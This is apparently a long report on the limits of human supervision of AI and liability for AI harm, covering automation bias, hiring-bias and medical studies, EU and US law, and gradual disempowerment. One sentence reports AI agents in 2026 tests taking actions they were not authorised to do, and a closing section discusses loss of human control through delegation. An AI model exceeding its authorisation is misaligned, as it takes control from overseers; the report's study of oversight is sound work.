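Researchers can put the same questions to an assistant many times, as the EBU did, and publish the error rate. This shows what the assistant tends to write, but not what answer a particular saver received on a given day. The company that runs the assistant may know, if it keeps a log of the answers. It could then search for every conversation that contained a given mistake and send each person a correction, which no newspaper can do. But it would have to search private conversations, and someone outside the company would need to check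 that it had sent the corrections.

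## Whether human supervisors can catch and correct mistakes

Nearly every safeguard for farms, funds, employers and newsrooms needs a person at some point, whether to approve a contract change, read an audit or respond to an alert. These safeguards fail if supervisors cannot notice mistakes or have no power to correct them.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Psychologists raised this problem long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

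Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and he has to step in when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. He also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

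Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

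Hiring software could have the same effect. If it handles the ordinary applications, the recruiter gets the unusual ones, such as a career changer with a foreign certificate. She would once have compared that person with the hundreds of ordinary applicants whose CVs she had read, but she would now rarely see those CVs.

Bainbridge suggested alarms, automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and regular practice at the controls or on a simulator. She also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a control system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the system no longer can. A language model's failure is not obvious when it fills a gap in its information with a plausible guess.

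### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs time, information, skill, the authority to overrule the system, and a workable fallback. The table shows what these might mean for a recruiter who checks an AI's shortlist.

| Requirement | What it looks like | How an employer can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She has several minutes for each CV | It sets a target of 300 CVs a day |
| Information | She can read the full CVs, including rejected ones | It shows her only scores and the AI's summaries |
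| Skill | She regularly shortlists people without the software | It hires reviewers who have never done so |
| Authority | She can change the list herself | It makes her justify every change but no approvals |
| Fallback | Staff can fill the job if the software is off | It has dismissed everyone who knew how |

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) divides the personal requirements differently. An effective supervisor must be able to affect the outcome, know enough about the situation, have self-control, and want to do the job properly, though some jobs need more knowledge or power than others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that employers can encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying. That may be hard, since Bainbridge described watching a machine as very boring but very responsible.

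An employer can also call someone a supervisor without giving her a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment with a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash. In a real accident, a supervisor in that position might still be blamed for a crash she could not have prevented.

### How many mistakes a review can catch

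Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 5,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 100 mistakes. Five reviewers each check 80 decisions, spending six minutes on each in an eight-hour day. Together they see 400 decisions, or 8%. If they pick cases at random and notice half the mistakes in front of them,

mistakes caught = 100 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 4.

The other 96 reach the public. The table changes one assumption at a time.

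| Change | Mistakes caught each day |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 100 |
| Reviewers notice every mistake they see | 8 of 100 |
| The agency hires five more reviewers | 8 of 100 |
| The agency hires enough reviewers to check everything (63 in all) | 50 of 100 |
| A program chooses the 400 cases, and they include 60 of the mistakes | 30 of 100 |
| The software makes 50,000 decisions and the agency hires nobody | 4 of 1,000 |

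Reviewers can also introduce mistakes. Of the 400 decisions they see, about 392 are correct. If they wrongly reverse just over 1% of those, they do more harm than good, assuming all mistakes are equally serious.

A small sample is much better at revealing a pattern than at catching every mistake. Each of the day's 100 mistakes has a 4% chance of being noticed, so the reviewers have about a 98% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). If a single faulty rule like Robodebt's caused all 100, one alert reviewer could therefore expose it, but if the mistakes were unrelated, finding one would help only one person.

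### Whether people improve a system's decisions

Whether reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil depends largely on whether they are better at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each effect as a difference between average scores divided by the standard deviation, so that different tasks could be compared. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new.

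| Comparison | Experiments from 2020–23 | Experiments with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In a 2024 analysis, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of them was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54.

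Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI. In the other, people identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, supervisors help most with tasks that people already do well, and an institution has the least reason to hand those decisions to an AI.

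The results behind these averages differ widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. The later figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers. The margins of error for the two figures overlap, so the later figure does not show that results have become worse.

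In most of the earlier experiments, people made a decision after seeing an AI's suggestion, which is more like approving an action than monitoring an agent for a week. The analyses also measure performance, which is not the only reason to involve a person. A rejected applicant may want someone to listen to an objection, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

### Following biased advice

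The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether such a review would correct a biased program in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

The study analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 Americans recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Participants chose without advice in the first round and with recommendations from a simulated AI in the next three. The table gives the estimated results for well-paid jobs.

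| Bias in the AI's advice | AI favoured white candidates | People chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted biased advice slightly when the bias was extreme and hardly at all when it was moderate. Even those who called the advice poor were influenced by it. When the advice was severely biased against white candidates, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs than they had been without advice.

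The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job was at stake. Because the four candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The discrimination appeared only when Wilson and colleagues added up hundreds of choices.

A conscientious recruiter with one shortlist might not see such a bias either, even with plenty of time. Somebody would have to count who got through across many shortlists, as New York's audits are supposed to do. Human review of each decision and an audit of the whole system catch different problems, so an employer needs both.

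### Lessons from medicine

Researchers have measured automation bias more closely in medicine than in farming, pension funds, hiring or news selection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

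The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came from a simulated product that made far more mistakes than the systems hospitals use, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists follow bad advice at work, but they show that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

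People can also miss what a machine fails to flag. Ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI had missed, they typically found 71% without its help and 39% with it. The test was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.

Doctors, however, do not simply copy what a machine writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A statistical program could barely distinguish the two sets of notes. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught a serious chatbot error.

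Medicine also provides mixed evidence on skill loss. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. Sánchez reports that in colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain some of the fall.

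Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used AI in colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before AI use to 27.2% after it among experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

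The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. But some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

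A recruiter or fund manager might lose skill faster or slower than a doctor who still performs the whole procedure with AI help. If the main danger is a temporary loss of skill, humans could take over from the AI after a period of practice, but not immediately in an emergency.

### When checking works

The best evidence in favour of supervision is a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, AI gave each scan a risk score, and most scans then went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and reduced radiologists' reading by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common, so the reduction in reading did not appear to come from missing dangerous cases.

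This is targeted review, as in the version of the benefits agency example where a program chooses the cases to review. It suits radiology because a radiologist can quickly examine the marked part of an image, and later diagnoses reveal what everyone missed. Most shortlists of job applicants can't be checked that quickly, and employers seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Results have been less encouraging for open-ended work. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complicated cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, though the trial did not test this.

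Targeting human review also depends on knowing which decisions are doubtful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants questions on subjects ranging from science to spotting deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly. Sending questions to people when the model was unsure raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

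People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly which questions people should review could not have added much. The model was also about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. More expert reviewers might have done better, but they too would have needed a way to find the questions the model got wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time, and found that people gained more from those whose confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

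Xu and colleagues then tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions that were hardest for it. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions and did not get significantly better at the questions the model got wrong, so the method is useful for getting work done but much less useful for supervision.

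Splitting a question into parts and giving people the doubtful parts helped with some research and reading tasks, but not with detecting deception. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, dividing the work was also associated with better results, though the analysis cannot show that the division caused them.

Another approach is to make checks independent. If two reviewers each catch half the mistakes and the ones they miss are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If both first read the same persuasive explanation from the AI, they may miss the same mistakes, and the second reviewer adds little. A recruiter could write down her own choice before seeing the AI's, and a farmer could test the soil before reading why the model recommends more nitrogen. This takes longer, so it is practical only for important decisions or a sample of ordinary ones.

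### Old limits and growing ones

Most of these limits on human supervision already apply to narrow automation. Bainbridge described how operators got bored and lost skill in plants that used no AI, and the colonoscopy systems do only one task. Knight Capital's staff failed to act on warnings about ordinary trading software. A printed points table could produce a biased shortlist that looked reasonable to each recruiter who approved it.

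Fluent explanations could make automation bias worse. A farmer can check a moisture controller's reading against a second probe, but to check an AI manager's convincing paragraph about a nitrogen deficiency, he may have to examine the crop himself, which is the work he wanted to hand over. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in bad advice.

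Nobody has yet shown how much fluency itself adds. Sánchez considers the effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, but their 2026 analysis associated explanations with a larger improvement over people working alone. An explanation that cites a line of a CV is also easier to check than a score of 62 with no explanation.

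The volume of decisions to review is also an old problem, but general-purpose AI extends it to work that was once too varied to automate, such as answering letters and negotiating with suppliers. AI can help choose which cases to review, though Xu and colleagues warn that an AI supervisor may share blind spots with the system it monitors.

In tests in 2026, AI agents also did things they were not authorised to do. Supervisors therefore need to check for actions outside the tasks they assigned, which they do not need to do with a moisture controller.

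Human supervision is an old safeguard that weakens as institutions delegate more, and fastest where checking the work properly takes as long as doing it. A farmer can carefully read three contract changes a week, but if an AI manager proposes 300, he will probably approve most of them unread. A spending cap works however many changes it proposes.

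## Who answers for the harm in law

Under existing law, somebody usually has to answer for harm caused by AI on farms and in pension funds, hiring and news selection, but the injured person may struggle to prove what happened. If a farmer approves 300 contract changes without reading them, for example, a court would normally hold him to them. Some philosophers think AI can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Others worry that institutions will always find a person to blame, and that it will often be the wrong person.

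### The responsibility gap

The best-known case that machines can create responsibility gaps, harms that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, is *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between different actions.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. Operators who follow the manual control the machine and answer for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers instead.
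3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while it works, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do and no manual can describe it.
4. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.
6. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

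In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping uses less battery power, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

An obvious reply is that somebody chose to sell a robot dog that changes how it moves, and somebody else chose to let it loose near a child. Both could know that it might do something unexpected without foreseeing that it would gallop. Owners of real dogs are in much the same position, and in many countries they have to pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

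Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote about lifts that learn from a building's traffic, he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. That defence is stronger for a remote clinic with no pathologist, another of his examples, than for a farmer who could have used a moisture controller or asked an agronomist.

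Someone who chooses to take a risk can fairly be asked to pay for the harm that follows, or to explain why the risk was worth taking, but is not always to blame. A farmer who tests an AI manager, caps its spending and still suffers a freak error has arguably done nothing wrong, like a careful driver who hits a child who runs into the road.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but courts often award compensation without blaming anyone. Even if they were careful themselves, employers generally have to pay for harm caused by their employees' mistakes at work, and manufacturers for injuries caused by defective products.

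The third step also doesn't fully fit current language models. In most commercial products, the model's parameters stay fixed until the developer releases an update. The model can still surprise its owner, as when models in HarvestBench drove over more animals because their instructions included a section on the controls. But investigators can run the same version again with the same instructions, if somebody kept them. They could not do that with a robot dog that had rewritten its own program since the accident.

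### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, Elish's idea is that a person working with a complex automated system may similarly absorb the blame when the whole system malfunctions. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

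In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the crash mainly on her inattention, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

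Vasquez was at fault, so she is not a pure example. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely needed her, and Bainbridge had argued decades earlier that even motivated people do this kind of job badly. The subpostmasters convicted because of Horizon's faults are a clearer example, since they could not inspect the system.

A crumple zone is almost the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody takes the blame despite having too little control to deserve it. It is also harder to notice, since the case looks closed once a court has convicted someone. Laws that require a human to approve every decision could create more crumple zones if employers appoint reviewers without giving them time or authority.

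### A wrong dose of weedkiller

Suppose a farmer pays an agronomy company for advice. The company uses an app from a software vendor, and the app runs on a language model from another developer. The app recommends 3 litres of weedkiller per hectare where 1 litre would be enough. The agronomist forwards the recommendation, a contractor sprays the field, and some of the spray drifts onto a neighbour's sugar beet. The neighbour loses a crop worth €40,000.

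The contractor is the easiest person to pursue legally. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, under American pesticide law whoever applies the chemical remains responsible for compliance, even when following an AI's recommendation. If the label allows at most 2 litres, the contractor could have read it and refused to apply more. He is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he controlled the step that broke the rule.

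If the label allows 4 litres, however, the dose is legal but unwise, and he may have had no reason to question it. If the app also loaded the dose straight into the sprayer, he controlled little except whether to start. He would still answer for spraying in a strong wind, but blaming him for the dose would come close to what Elish describes.

The table shows roughly what the neighbour would have to prove against each party in an ordinary claim for carelessness. The details vary by country.

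| Party | What the neighbour must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | He broke the label's rules or sprayed carelessly, and the spray killed the beet | Showing that the spray came from this field |
| Farmer | He chose a careless contractor, or ordered a dose he should have doubted | Farmers often don't answer for an independent contractor's mistakes, though some courts make an exception for dangerous work such as spraying |
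| Agronomist | A competent agronomist would have caught the dose, and she owed a duty to neighbours as well as to her client | She may say that the app had been reliable for years |
| Software vendor | It tested or designed the app carelessly, and this led to the dose | The vendor holds the logs, the instructions and the test results |
| Model developer | The model itself was unfit for this use, and the developer should have known | The vendor chose the use, and the developer may have warned against it |

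The further a defendant is from the field, the more the neighbour has to find out about the software. He can show that the contractor sprayed on a windy afternoon without knowing anything about AI. To win against the model developer, he has to distinguish the model's part in the harm from that of the vendor's instructions, the field data and the agronomist's decision to forward the result.

He also has to show that the wrong dose made a difference, since even 1 litre per hectare might have killed some of his beet. If a crop that would die at the right dose would also die at the wrong one, then for a crop that died,

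chance that the overdose made the difference = (risk at the wrong dose − risk at the right dose) ÷ risk at the wrong dose.

Suppose the beet had an 80% chance of dying at 3 litres and a 30% chance at 1 litre, the right dose. If it died after the overdose, the probability that the right dose would have spared it is 62.5%. That is enough for courts in Britain and the United States that require a cause to be more likely than not. If the risk at the right dose was 50%, the probability is only 37.5% and the claim over the dose fails, even though the app raised the risk by 30 percentage points. The neighbour might still win against the contractor, because spraying in the wind would then be the more likely cause.

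In practice, he would probably claim against the contractor or the farmer, whose insurer would pay and then decide whether to claim against the vendor. The vendor's contract may limit its liability to customers, so a farmer or agronomist could have to pay for most of the loss caused by an error in the app. Mondaq advises farm businesses to settle in their contracts who pays if software causes a crop loss, which is easier for a large agribusiness than for someone who accepted the app's terms on a phone.

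Everyone may also have been careful. The vendor may have tested the app on thousands of fields, the agronomist may have checked the dose against the label, and the contractor may have sprayed on a calm day. A court that requires proof of carelessness would then leave the neighbour with the loss. This is the closest the example comes to a responsibility gap, but ordinary accidents can have the same result. Legislators can prevent this result by making one party pay regardless of fault and letting that party buy insurance.

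### What product law changes

For some harms, product liability law lets an injured person hold a manufacturer liable by proving that a product was defective and caused the damage, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. American courts used to treat standalone software as outside this law. Mondaq reports that they have recently let such claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, and against social media companies, by asking how the software functions rather than whether it is a physical object. Neither decision established that the software was defective. The chatbot case was settled in January 2026.

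A revised EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It also addresses Matthias's third step. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Under the directive's introductory text, manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On that approach, the maker of the robot dog could not avoid liability by arguing that the dog learned to gallop by itself.

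Manufacturers can still usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Much of Matthias's gap would return if courts accepted that defence for every surprising output of a language model, but little of it would if they treated such outputs as a known property of these models.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

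The neighbour can't claim for his beet under the directive, because it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. He could claim for poisoned vegetables in his own garden, but for a €40,000 commercial crop he has to rely on national law, which usually means proving carelessness. The European Commission proposed another directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

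### How the law covers the four sectors

Most laws written for AI apply to decisions about identifiable people, so they address hiring far more than farming or investment. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| Sector | Who already answers | Rules aimed at automated systems | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Whoever applies the chemical or drives the machine, and sometimes the farmer or adviser | Few outside machinery safety | Proving the cause |
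| Pensions | Trustees and other fiduciaries | No main AI law lists investment decisions | A bad result does not prove a breach of duty |
| Hiring | The employer, and possibly its vendor | EU duties from December 2027, Colorado's from January 2027, New York City's audits | Getting records |
| News | Publishers for what they publish, large platforms for their duties under EU law | The EU's Digital Services Act | Readers rarely have a claim of their own |

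The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, or helps decide on promotion, dismissal or the allocation of tasks based on behaviour. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months and tell applicants about the system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

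Farm management software is not on the list, although a driverless tractor may have to meet safety rules for machinery. The financial entries cover judging a person's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, so they don't apply to a fund's choice of shares. Ordinary news ranking is not on the list either. The European Parliament wanted to include the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms, but negotiators dropped that from the final text. The list does cover systems intended to influence elections or how people vote.

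An AI manager could therefore poison a river or lose a tenth of a pension fund without counting as high-risk under this list, while a program that sorts 20 applications for a café job would count. The list makes some sense if the aim is to protect people's rights, since environmental and financial laws already apply to the river and the pension fund, but it makes less sense as a ranking of possible damage.

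### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new version drops the duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms and the requirement for yearly impact assessments. It keeps or adds duties that apply to individual decisions.

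The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers employment, lending, insurance and several other fields, but not farming, and it excludes search and content moderation. An employer has to tell people that it uses an automated system before the system materially influences a decision. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer has to describe the system's role and explain how to find out the system's name and version and the kinds of personal data it used.

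The definition of material influence includes ranking, so it appears to cover the applicants in the earlier example whose applications a recruiter never read because the software ranked them too low. They would at least learn that a program had been involved. They could also correct wrong facts, such as a missing job in accounts payable, but the law does not require employers to correct a score, so an applicant could not insist that her 62 out of 100 should have been 80.

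Applicants can also ask for a human review. The law requires the reviewer to have training, the power to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. These requirements cover most of what a supervisor needs, but the statute does not mention time for the review.

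Employers have to offer a review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Reviewing all 350 applicants whose applications went unread would take 35 hours at six minutes each. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), under rules adopted in November, a company that refuses a review must support that decision with specific evidence, but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues.

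Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights to notice and review. An applicant who suspects discrimination can still sue under other laws. *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the act sets out how courts may divide fault between the system's developer and the company using it. *Mobley v. Workday* is testing a similar question about vendors under federal law. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the act also voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of such systems. A large vendor therefore could not use its standard contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to a small employer.

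California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that restricts the use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) notes that he had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which would have covered hiring. The new law takes effect in July 2027 and will not help rejected applicants, because it does not cover hiring.

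GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text of SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person has to corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that this happened. The reviewer may use the same data the software used. If a warehouse scanner missed half of a worker's parcels, a reviewer could check the software's sums against the scanner's records and confirm a mistaken dismissal. Asking the worker's supervisor would be a better check, but the law makes that optional.

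The law is stronger on the burden of proof. In proceedings over the human check, once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The worker therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the decision from records that only the employer holds.

However, workers cannot sue under the law alone, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). State and local authorities enforce the law, although workers may try to use another California statute that lets them pursue labour violations. The article also notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer can avoid sending the notice by claiming that the software was only one factor, and the worker may never learn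 that there was anything to challenge.

The law names farm labour contractors among the employers it covers, so if software selects a fruit picker in California for dismissal, the picker will have a right to a human check. The sugar beet grower gets no special protection from software that chooses doses.

### Trustees and the standard of care

British pension trustees remain accountable for work they delegate. In Actuarial Post, Chris Varley gives the example of Air Canada, which had to answer for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

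People can be accountable for a pension fund without having to pay for every loss. Under Britain's Pensions Act 1995, trustees are not responsible for a fund manager's mistakes if they took reasonable steps to make sure the manager was qualified and competent. American law is similar. Invesco's *Fiduciary Considerations in the Evolving World of AI* describes the main federal law on workplace pensions as concerned with process rather than outcomes. People who run a plan have to act loyally and prudently, and they cannot substitute AI for their own judgement. The article adds that the Department of Labor has not yet issued formal guidance on AI.

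This standard deals reasonably well with a trustee who lets a chatbot pick shares and never checks the results. It works less well when 100 funds make the same mistake. Courts judge prudence partly by what a careful person in a similar position would do, and each trustee could point out that 99 other funds had bought the same well-regarded model. All of them might have followed a sensible process and still left their members poorer. The law makes each trustee responsible for one fund, but it makes no trustee responsible for ρ, the correlation between the funds' errors. Regulators of the whole financial system can act to reduce that correlation, but pension savers cannot easily sue them if they don't.

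### Misinformed readers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed not based on profiling the reader, assess risks to public debate and elections, pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

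These duties are owed mainly to the public. A reader who missed a report on a hospital closure because a feed ranked it low would struggle to show a loss a court could measure. In the United States, a federal statute also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

A company should be easier to sue over answers its AI assistant writes than over words its users write. But libel law covers only false statements about the person suing, so it does not protect readers who rely on other bad information. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, noting, among other things, that the journalist had not believed the answer and that OpenAI warned users about errors. A saver who sold at a loss after reading a false answer about her pension fund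 would have a different kind of claim, and she would need a saved copy of the answer.

### Who keeps the records

The sugar beet grower could probably find out how much weedkiller the contractor used. EU law requires professional pesticide users to record the product, dose, time and place, and keep the records for at least three years. These records show what the contractor did but not why the app recommended it. To find out why, the grower would need the exact version of the model, the vendor's instructions, the field data and the original answer.

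Colorado's act requires companies to keep records for three years, which can include software versions and change logs, but only for the kinds of decisions it covers. The AI Act's logging duties don't apply either, since farm management is not on its list. If the vendor has since updated the model and deleted its logs, nobody can reproduce the recommendation, even if the vendor cooperates.

Disclosure orders can fill part of this gap once a lawsuit has begun. But a company cannot disclose records it never kept, and paying an agronomist and a software expert could use up much of a €40,000 claim. The law could require vendors of spraying advice to keep each recommendation, with the software version and instructions that produced it, for as long as contractors have to keep their spray records. This would cost little compared with those expert fees, and would also help the contractor show where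 the dose came from.

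## Whether separate delegations add up to a loss of human control

If thousands of farms, funds and employers each lawfully hand a few more decisions to AI, people may end up with less say over the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues call that outcome gradual disempowerment, though critics have challenged most of the steps in their argument. A court can decide who pays for one wrong dose of weedkiller, but it would have no case to hear about the wider loss of control, because each delegation was lawful.

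The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a related danger in 2025. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, his critique of both scenarios. Kasirzadeh expects several less severe harms from AI to accumulate: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and rights violations. In this account, they weaken institutions until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, institutions may run smoothly while serving people less and less. A series of bank failures caused by AI would therefore support Kasirzadeh's account more than theirs.

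### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

The first premise is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that nobody was in charge overall, but human decisions shaped most outcomes, and institutions that failed people badly enough eventually lost their cooperation. The premise requires only this weak form of control.

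Retired people are a harder case, because they receive pensions and healthcare without working. A reader of Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute little to them. Another reader answered that workers care about their relatives, but added that societies have sometimes killed or sterilised people they considered a burden. Workers' care for their relatives explains how a minority can live well without working, but it is little guide to a society that needs hardly anyone's work.

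Oil states come closest to a test of this question. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidised services. Saudi citizens are fairly well off but have little say in how the country is run, so their situation looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.

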